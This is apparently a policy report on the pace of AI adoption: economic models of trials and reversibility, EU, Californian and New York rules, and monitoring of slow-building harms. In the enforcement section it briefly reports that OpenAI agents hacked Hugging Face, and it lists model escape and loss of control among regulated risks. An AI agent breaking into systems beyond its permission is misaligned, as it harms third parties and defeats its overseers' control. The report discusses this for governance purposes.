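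In one numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. If disaster strikes, each sector that has switched to the new technology has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. The best plan is therefore to switch gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adding others as the estimated danger falls. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption under this plan takes about 40 years.

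Surprisingly, if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses only a small part of them.

This effect can be strong. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a loss that starts at £1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever is equivalent to losing 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about £71, today. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, the equivalent is 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or £500. The loss from getting stuck with the faster-growing technology is therefore about seven times as large, but for a given lead over the old technology, one more year of using either brings the same benefit.

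This result depends on the damage being very large. In the example, a disaster does damage worth between one and five times everything each sector produces with the new technology, and a stuck sector suffers that damage forever. Where the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner. The example also assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector that waits loses almost nothing in the early years. That assumption seems wrong for AI tools that already save their users a lot of time. The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not a timetable for AI.

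Companies left to themselves would switch too early in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, and so be among the first to adopt a technology that it should be the last to adopt.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning by making it depend on adoption. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of adoption, so adoption at 10% of its maximum gives a 10% chance of discovery. Full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

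Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 1 per period, and also causes damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful. If nobody could learn anything from adoption, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Suppose the chance is 30%. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful, so society can stop if it is. There is a 70% chance that AI is safe and society gains another 1 in the second period. If people value that later gain at 0.9, it adds 0.63 on average, and the whole plan is worth 0.43. In this example, society should adopt AI fully despite the expected initial loss, and this remains true until the chance of harm reaches about 39%.

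The plan works only because society can stop if the news is bad. If first-period adoption is permanent, the prospect of learning leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same costs and benefits, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 69% of full adoption when there is. Someone who puts it at 27% would avoid AI altogether if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 45% when there is.

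Gans compares learning from use with learning from time alone, which Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a society that cannot learn.

| People learn from | Reversible adoption | Permanent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| Time alone | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

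The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well when conditions there resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials, but less well when the effect depends on how people respond to one another. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everyone uses it.

Countries can learn from each other's experience, so each has a reason to let others adopt AI first. If they all wait, nobody learns from use. Gans also leaves out the danger that AI concentrates power, because it is unclear whether any experiment could teach people much about it. This is a large omission for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, since people who gain power from AI may be able to stop others from reversing its adoption.

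### When developers and regulators disagree

Economists often recommend taxing an externality so that whoever causes the damage pays for it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that a tax on actual damage works if developers and society agree about the risk, but fails if developers are more optimistic.

Suppose a developer would make £10 million by releasing a model that may cause £100 million of damage. The regulator thinks the chance of damage is 30%, which makes the expected cost £30 million, so the developer should not release it. But if the developer would be taxed for the full damage and honestly believes the chance is 5%, it expects to pay only £5 million and goes ahead. Limited liability can also lead the developer to release the model, even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk. If it could pay at most £20 million before going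 bankrupt, a 30% chance of damage would cost it only £6 million on average.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the damage. That would prevent the release in this example, but it would not produce trials of the right size, because optimistic developers would still want to include too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, and they would then pretend to be worried to lower their tax.

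Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. If there is little uncertainty about the harm, the regulator allows full release at once. If there is a lot of uncertainty, it limits the developer to a trial of a certain size and uses the results to decide between release and withdrawal. In their model, this rule gives the best possible outcome without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

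However, they judge outcomes by society's beliefs and assume that developers are never the more pessimistic side. If the regulator is wrong, the same rule could keep a useful product off the market. The result also changed as the model developed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that neither required testing nor regulatory approval was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. That change is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one ranking of the policies.

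*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) also supports firm limits. It models a developer that learns privately about the risks. If disasters are rare but extreme, each stretch without one can make the developer slightly more hopeful, perhaps just enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. An ordinary tax can then leave society exposed to very large losses, whereas a fixed limit on development prevents them. The regulator can raise the limit as its own evidence improves.

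### A worked example

An example shows when a trial is worth delaying full adoption. Suppose that over 20 years, full adoption of an AI system yields a net benefit of 1 unit a year if the system is safe and −2 units a year if it is harmful. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and five years of use at any scale will reveal whether it is. Future years count as much as the present.

If society adopts the system fully and can abandon it, it has a 70% chance of gaining 20 and a 30% chance of losing 10 before people stop using it, so the average gain is 11 (14 − 3). If it cannot abandon the system, the possible loss rises from 10 to 40, and the average gain falls to 2 (14 − 12).

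Society could also start with a trial at 5% of full adoption. The trial itself adds almost no value. After five years, there is a 70% chance that the system proves safe, in which case society gains 15 over the remaining years. The plan is therefore worth about 10.5.

| Plan | Harm costs 2 a year | Harm costs 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, reversible | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% trial, then decide | 10.5 | 10.4 |
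| Full adoption, permanent | 2.0 | −10.0 |

Reversible full adoption and the trial differ only in what the other 95% do during the first five years. If the harm is 2 a year, full adoption gains 0.1 a year on average in that period (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2), so it is slightly better than the trial. If the harm is 4 a year, full adoption loses 0.5 a year on average, so the trial is clearly better, even though society could still reverse full adoption. The two plans are equally good when the harm is about 2.3 a year.

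Whether society can turn back matters much more here than whether it chooses a trial or full adoption. With the smaller harm, choosing the trial lowers the value by about 0.5, while being unable to abandon full adoption lowers it by 9. So a chance of about 6% that society will be unable to turn back is enough to make the trial the better plan. Even if the trial's users could never stop, the trial would still be worth about 10.1, because everyone else could stay out.

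### What a longer latency changes

None of the three main models deals directly with harm that develops slowly and out of sight. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster may take decades to arrive, but no damage builds up in the meantime. Asbestos was different because workers had already breathed in the dust by the time the harm became visible. Guerreiro and colleagues allow the harm in a trial to differ from the long-run harm, but they assume the error averages zero. That assumption doesn't fit slow harm, which nearly always looks smaller in a trial than it later becomes. Claims about the effects of latency are therefore inferences from these models, not results proved in the papers.

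Delay makes learning from use less valuable. If people in the worked example take 15 years to learn the truth instead of five, and harm reduces value by 2 a year, reversible full adoption is worth 5.0 instead of 11.0. Being able to turn back adds only 3 to the value of full adoption, compared with 9 before, because most of the damage has happened by the time people know to stop.

A longer latency widens the gap between a trial and full adoption, but the size of the harm determines which is better. With the smaller harm, the trial is now worth 3.6, further behind full adoption than before, because society gives up 15 years of probable benefits while waiting for the results. With the larger harm, the trial is worth 3.1 and full adoption loses 4.0.

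Dependence on the system can change which option is better. Suppose each year of full adoption brings a 10% chance that society becomes unable to give up the system. The chance that this has happened is then about 41% after five years and 79% after 15. With the smaller harm, full adoption is worth 7.3 if the truth emerges after five years and 2.6 if it emerges after 15. The trial is better in both cases, because a society in which only 5% use the system can still do without it.

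People can therefore lose reversibility gradually, or take steps to keep it. Firms may dismiss the staff who know the old method. Gans points out that developers may also stop working on other designs, so a safer one is not ready when people need it. Nuclear power is a precedent, since military needs influenced which reactors engineers developed, at the expense of safety and efficiency. Funding some alternatives before anyone needs them would make switching easier later.

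Stopping may also not be enough to undo the harm. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who make less effort to learn because AI gives them good personal advice. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, their shared general knowledge can eventually vanish. According to an MIT summary, recovery would then require a temporary moratorium on AI agents, long enough to rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice. Once a society had passed this tipping point, it could not recover just by reducing accuracy to a level that would have been safe at the start.

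Delayed harm is also a reason to expand slowly after a trial begins. Suppose 5% of firms start using a tool whose harm takes five years to appear. If the number of users doubles every year, every firm will have the tool before anyone sees the first harm. If the number grows by 20% a year, only about 12% of firms will have it by then. The harm still takes five years to appear with slower growth, but fewer firms will have to change course when it appears.

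*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes closest to covering this case. In its model, people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes, and some side effects appear only after enough use and enough time. The paper recommends a speed limit, a cap on how far developers can expand a technology in each period, which regulators adjust as they learn. Among the policies the paper considers, a speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when regulators do not know what developers will discover. Going slowly can also allow time to develop safeguards. The paper does not say how high the limit should be for AI.

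They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from developing them. This is reasonable evidence that people learn well from using AI systems when harms appear quickly, but much weaker evidence when harms take five or ten years to appear.

### Harms that a small trial would miss

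The trial does well in the worked example because any amount of use reveals whether the system is harmful. On Gans's assumption, a 5% trial would have only a 5% chance of revealing a harmful system. Suppose that everyone adopts the system after an uneventful trial, and that five years of full use then reveal whether it is harmful. With the larger harm, the trial plan would be worth about 4.7 instead of 10.4. Immediate full adoption, at 8.0, would be better, because under the trial plan society would wait five years, learn almost nothing and then take the same risk.

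Whether a trial can be both safe and certain to produce useful information therefore depends on how many users it needs. Guerreiro and colleagues include this number in their model as the smallest group that is certain to be informative. If it is a few thousand, a regulator can learn what it needs while keeping almost everyone out of danger. If it is the whole population, only full release is certain to be informative.

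Technology-level hazards can often be measured with few users. AISI needed only four days to measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network, and the result did not depend on how many other people had the model. A trial with a few thousand trusted users might include no criminals, but evaluators can attempt the attacks themselves. For a fast and severe hazard of this kind, evaluators can therefore learn a lot during a short delay.

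Systemic hazards are different because the number of users is part of the cause. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI displaces the same number of workers whether adoption is fast or slow. Displaced workers need retraining, but places are limited. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently. If it takes 4.4 years, the queues for retraining grow, wages fall in the jobs displaced workers move into, and 26% leave. The faster transition would have to raise productivity by 7.2% to be worthwhile overall.

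These figures depend on the number of retraining places, and governments could reduce the harm by adding places in advance. But a trial in 5% of firms would displace so few workers that they could retrain without a long wait. The trial could accurately show that nearly all of them found new work and still be a poor guide to what would happen if every firm adopted AI at once.

The loss of shared knowledge would be just as hard to detect, since the trial's users could still rely on what everyone else was learning. In the trainee example, a trial would measure the full benefit to participating firms but almost none of the harm, because they could still recruit experts trained elsewhere. Adding more scattered firms would not correct this error, but it would make the organisers more confident in the result.

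A better trial would cover a whole market. If every employer in one region adopted the same tools, shortages and queues could develop there while the rest of the country kept its old practices. The trial would probably still understate the harm, because employers could recruit from other regions and workers could move away. It would also have to last as long as the harm takes to develop, which could be ten years or more for the supply of experts.

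The case for a small trial is strongest for technology-level hazards. Waiting or running a small trial probably won't reveal much about systemic hazards, and wide use may reveal the harm only after people have come to depend on AI. When adoption begins then matters less than whether it spreads slowly enough for people to notice the effects, and whether they can still reverse it when they do.

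## Rules for particular models and capabilities

When a test can reveal a danger within days, a government can require that test before anyone adopts the model. Most rules of this kind take a developer through the same steps:

1. A threshold, such as a level of ability or the computing power used in training, determines which models the rules cover.
2. The developer tests the model for particular dangers.
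3. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and tests again.
4. The developer releases the model, restricts access to it or keeps it back.
5. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act is a detailed example.

### What European law means by "systemic risk"

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Third, it must be able to spread widely through the companies and products that build on the models.

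The first condition limits the Act mostly to technology-level hazards. If thousands of banks relied on the same outdated model and it led them all to misjudge the same loans, a financial regulator would call the danger systemic. It probably would not count as systemic under the Act, because it does not come from the abilities of the most advanced models.

Much depends on the word "specific". In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh consider three readings:

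- The whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, since older models can also give some help with a cyberattack.
- The risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if ordinary models can do it too. Discrimination and false information would then qualify.

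They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. Under the second reading, a serious risk that is about the same in old and new models does not count, but a smaller risk that rises sharply with the newest models does.

### The computing threshold and how it ages

Regulators need a quick way to decide which models to examine. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models below this threshold and must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

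By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model half that size on the same text takes about 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

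A developer can work out the number of operations a training run will use before it starts, so a regulator could learn about a model before it has any dangerous ability. But this number is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and it becomes less reliable over time.

One reason is that developers keep using more computing power. CSET (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as above the threshold. About 30 publicly available models had passed it by April 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts about 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Most of these models will be well behind the best of their day.

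Developers also learn to produce the same ability with less computing power for training. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so a new model could have it without triggering the presumption. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and still miss some capable ones. Raising it would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more capable ones.

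A model can also make up for less training by using more computing power when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. None of the threshold rules it examines imposes duties based on computing power used after training. In Europe, developers who follow the voluntary code described below must reassess a covered model if this extra computing materially changes its abilities, but this requirement doesn't apply to models that were never covered.

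Regulators also largely have to trust the figures they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to check how much computing power a developer used.

A threshold based on measured ability would follow the danger more closely. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are almost certainly both above 10²⁵ operations, but only Astra could break into AISI's hardened network. However, someone has to test a model to find out whether an ability threshold applies to it. Computing power probably works best as a first filter for choosing which models to test, as long as someone keeps updating the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

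### From testing to release under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of covered models to assess and reduce systemic risks but says little about how. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that developers who follow it are complying with the Act. CSET reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta refused to sign it.

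The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part about dangerous models and repeats the law's three conditions as the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. It then lists six contributing characteristics: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage. Several of these are relevant to systemic hazards, but a risk could have most of them and still fall outside the definition if it is not specific to the most advanced models.

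Signatories always have to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Developers also have to consider other possible systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security, and concentration of power. Developers have more freedom with these risks because they first have to decide whether each one meets the definition of systemic risk.

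If a model might be good at hacking, its developer has to define measurable levels of hacking ability in advance, including at least one the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each level would need. The developer then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has to leave a safety margin in case the tests understate the model's ability or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead.

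The developer normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report on all this by the time the model goes on sale. For its most capable models, the developer has to update the report at least every six months unless little has changed. It also has to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

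If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short, but they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. They don't reduce latency, and they shorten detection and attribution delay only if the developer looks for harm. Developers must keep incident records for at least five years and technical documents for at least ten years after the model goes on sale. If a harm took 15 years to appear, the documents that could help explain it might be gone.

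The most important judgement under the Code is how much risk is acceptable, and CSET points out that companies make it themselves, although setting risk limits beforehand makes it harder to relax them just before a profitable release. The public sees at most summaries of the reports, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's limits are sensible.

### Whether only the frontier should count

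The experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter wanted its duties to apply to few companies. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the Code, they say they had assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also suggested a higher threshold, a fast way for developers to contest the presumption, and criteria based on capabilities.

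Staffing is a good practical argument for this. The chairs wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Thirty-six staff is between two and seven people per developer if the rules cover 5 to 15 developers, and about one for every three developers if they cover 100.

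Hacker and colleagues object that ordinary models can also do serious harm across a whole society. One of their examples is "nudification", in which people use image models far from the frontier to make fake sexual pictures of real people. They also describe a "moving target problem". Suppose hospitals across Europe depend on a model that was among the most advanced in 2025. When better models appear, its risks may no longer count as systemic under the law, even though the hospitals use it as before.

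But they accept that a government may reasonably limit expensive duties to the largest developers or most capable models. They object that the Act builds this practical choice into the definition, which implies that ordinary models cannot cause systemic risk at all. They therefore disagree with the chairs less than it first appears. It makes little sense to test whether an old image model can help with bioweapons, but the harm such a model does still needs some rule.

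The EU has other rules that could fill the gap. The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology. These duties are therefore based on exposure, while the AI Act's rules for models are based on the hazard. The AI Act also has separate rules for particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, whatever model it runs on.

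Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, however, that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent covers the nudification example and took effect on 2 December 2026. For the next year, though, the EU will have rules for models that could help build a weapon but not its main AI rules for software that rejects job applicants.

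### Enforcement so far

The duties for advanced models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models and order a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

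The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, according to reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. In one of these incidents, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

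Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the signatories complain more broadly that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. With a few dozen evaluators, the EU could probably check some of these claims but not all.

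### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

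New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different term, "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. That version would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and brought the definition close to California's, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The amended law is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

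| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of harm | Significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |
| Specific to the most advanced models | Yes | Not part of the definition |

The single-incident condition excludes diffuse harm, however large the total. If a model contributed to one death in each of 5,000 separate incidents, none would be catastrophic under these definitions. Europe's definition has no such condition, so it could cover the 5,000 deaths, but only if they came from an ability specific to the most advanced models. A shortage of experts after firms stop training juniors would probably meet neither the single-incident condition nor Europe's requirement about abilities.

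Harms defined this narrowly are much easier to test for than "harm to society as a whole." A company can work out fairly clearly what it has to look for, and a court can decide whether 50 people were hurt. The penalties are far smaller than Europe's, with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, so the laws probably influence the largest companies more through publicity than through fines.

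### Auditors under the White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

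The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. Until the standards exist, an auditor can check that a company follows its own policy but has no common measure of whether the policy is strict enough. If companies choose and pay their auditors, as they do in finance, the auditors will also have a reason to be less demanding.

Audits could still fix a weakness in the European system, where much depends on what developers declare. An auditor inside the company could check whether it ran the tests and reported every bad result. A law could require the same checks and punish a company that refused them, whereas under a voluntary accord the company would mainly risk embarrassment.

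### What one developer can do alone

A developer can also restrain itself without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the proposals included outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety without being accused of running a cartel. Constantin notes that Europe had already written much of this into law.

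In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

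In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

A six-week delay by one company can achieve very little. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on day 300 and a rival on day 303. If only Anthropic waits 42 days, it gets there on day 342, but the rival still gets there on day 303, so the capability arrives just three days later than it would have. If both companies wait 42 days, it arrives on day 342, a full six weeks later.

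The estimate is a forecast from a model, and it covers only one possible benefit of the delay. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's own model harder to steal, which matters even if a rival has a similar one. The delay might also make it easier for other companies to do the same. But one company's delay seems to give society very little extra time to prepare unless its competitors join in, and this is the main argument for putting such rules into law.

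### Limits of the nuclear comparison

People who want international rules for AI often point to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear governance works because a bomb needs rare materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can control and detect even in tiny traces. AI, by contrast, is software with many ordinary uses, and developers design it for as many people as possible. They would prefer something like the American system for approving drugs, with gradual release, audits and risk assessments.

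Training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, which creates a physical bottleneck of a kind, but only for making the model. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied by anyone who obtains the file containing it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Controls on chips would therefore have to apply before training, and controls on the file as soon as training ends.

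Rules that apply only at release may come too late, because someone could steal a model that its developer uses only internally, or the model could escape control during a test. The EU's Code therefore covers development as well as release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that never reach the public.

### How every model can pass

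Rules for particular models work best against dangers, such as hacking, that testers can trigger and that few developers can create. They work much less well when the harm depends on how many people use AI. Suppose that firms using AI instead of trainees leads to a shortage of experts, and that the damage rises with the square of the share of firms doing this, reaching 100 units if all of them do. Five developers each supply a fifth of the firms, and each considers damage below 10 units acceptable. Each developer's customers alone would cause only 4 units of damage, so all five developers would judge their own models acceptable, even though the total damage would be 100 units.

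A developer that assesses its own model in isolation will calculate damage of 4 units (100 × 0.2²), so all five models pass. Adding up the five assessments gives only 20 units, a fifth of the true damage. Each firm has assessed its own model correctly, but the other 80 units come from the firms' combined behaviour.

Making one developer stricter would not help much either. If it withdrew its model and its customers went back to hiring trainees, the damage would fall from 100 to 64. If the customers switched to one of the other four models, the damage would stay at 100.

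Under the Code, developers should consider how many users a model has and how it interacts with other AI systems. But a developer knows mostly about its own customers. To find the 100 units, it would need to know how many firms use its rivals' models and how many of those firms have stopped hiring trainees.

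## Policy for economy-wide and slow-building risk

Collecting information is one of four main kinds of policy for harms that build up slowly or across a whole economy. For example, a government could find out how many firms have stopped hiring trainees, because it can ask every employer the same questions, whichever developer supplies the AI.

| Policy | What it interrupts | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
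| Long-term monitoring | Delay in noticing harm and finding its cause | Statistical, labour and health agencies |
| Limits on shared dependence | Many organisations failing at once | Regulators of banks, hospitals and utilities |
| Protection of income and influence | Loss of bargaining power as AI replaces work | Legislatures |
| Compensation for delayed harm | Companies profiting now from harm that others bear later | Courts, legislatures and insurers |

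### Long-term monitoring

Asking employers about AI helps only if they are asked the right question. In 2025 New York began asking companies that give notice of a mass layoff whether AI was a reason. After a year, none had said it was, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Either AI had not contributed to these layoffs or companies were not admitting it, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers. The question would also miss the trainee example, because a firm can stop hiring trainees without laying anyone off.

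California's new rule has the same gap. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, requires employers to add information about AI to layoff notices when AI wholly or substantially causes the job losses. National Law Review's *California Puts AI's Workforce Impact on the Radar* (2026) describes the monthly AI-Unemployment Tracker that the state also launched in July to give early warning of job losses.

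Regular reports on hiring would be more useful. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require businesses that have more than 100 employees or are publicly traded to file them every year, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, but it still needed the governor's signature.

Two bills in Congress would collect national data on AI and work. One, described in National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would cover layoffs, hiring, unfilled roles and retraining at publicly traded companies and federal agencies. The other, summarised by Senator Warner's office in *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would let AI companies tell the Labor Department which tasks people use AI for. Together they would supply much of the data researchers now lack, but reporting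 under the second is voluntary, so a company with embarrassing data could withhold it.

Better data on who uses AI at work would help. Most employment studies rank jobs by what AI could do in them, and these rankings often fail to match actual use. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it about twice as much as predicted. A study that counts medical secretaries as heavily exposed will make any real difference between users and non-users harder to detect. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries by their actual adoption of AI and found no clear link with changes in employment.

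To measure effects on health, an agency would need to follow a large group of users for years, along with similar people who do not use the product. Suppose 5% of teenagers become depressed in a given year, and heavy use of a companion chatbot raises this to 6%. In a study of 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 non-users, there would be about 60 cases among the users and 50 among the non-users, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. With 10,000 in each group, there would be about 600 cases and 500, a gap that chance alone would produce well under 1% of the time.

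A long-term study comparing people who use generative AI with people who don't gets harder to start every year. By May 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used it. As non-users become rarer, they also become less typical, which makes them a worse comparison group. An agency that wants evidence in 2035 should probably recruit users and non-users now.

### Limits on shared dependence

If hospitals use several AI suppliers instead of one, most failures are small enough for other hospitals to help. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same supplier, which goes offline one day in 1,000. All 100 lose the system on that day. If they split evenly between four independent and equally reliable suppliers, each hospital still loses the system one day in 1,000, but a typical failure affects only 25 hospitals, and the other 75 can take their urgent patients.

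This works less well against wrong answers because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a problem called monoculture. A health regulator could measure this with a stress test that runs the same thousand patient records through every model hospitals rely on and counts the records that all of them misread. No hospital could do this alone, since it sees only its own model's results.

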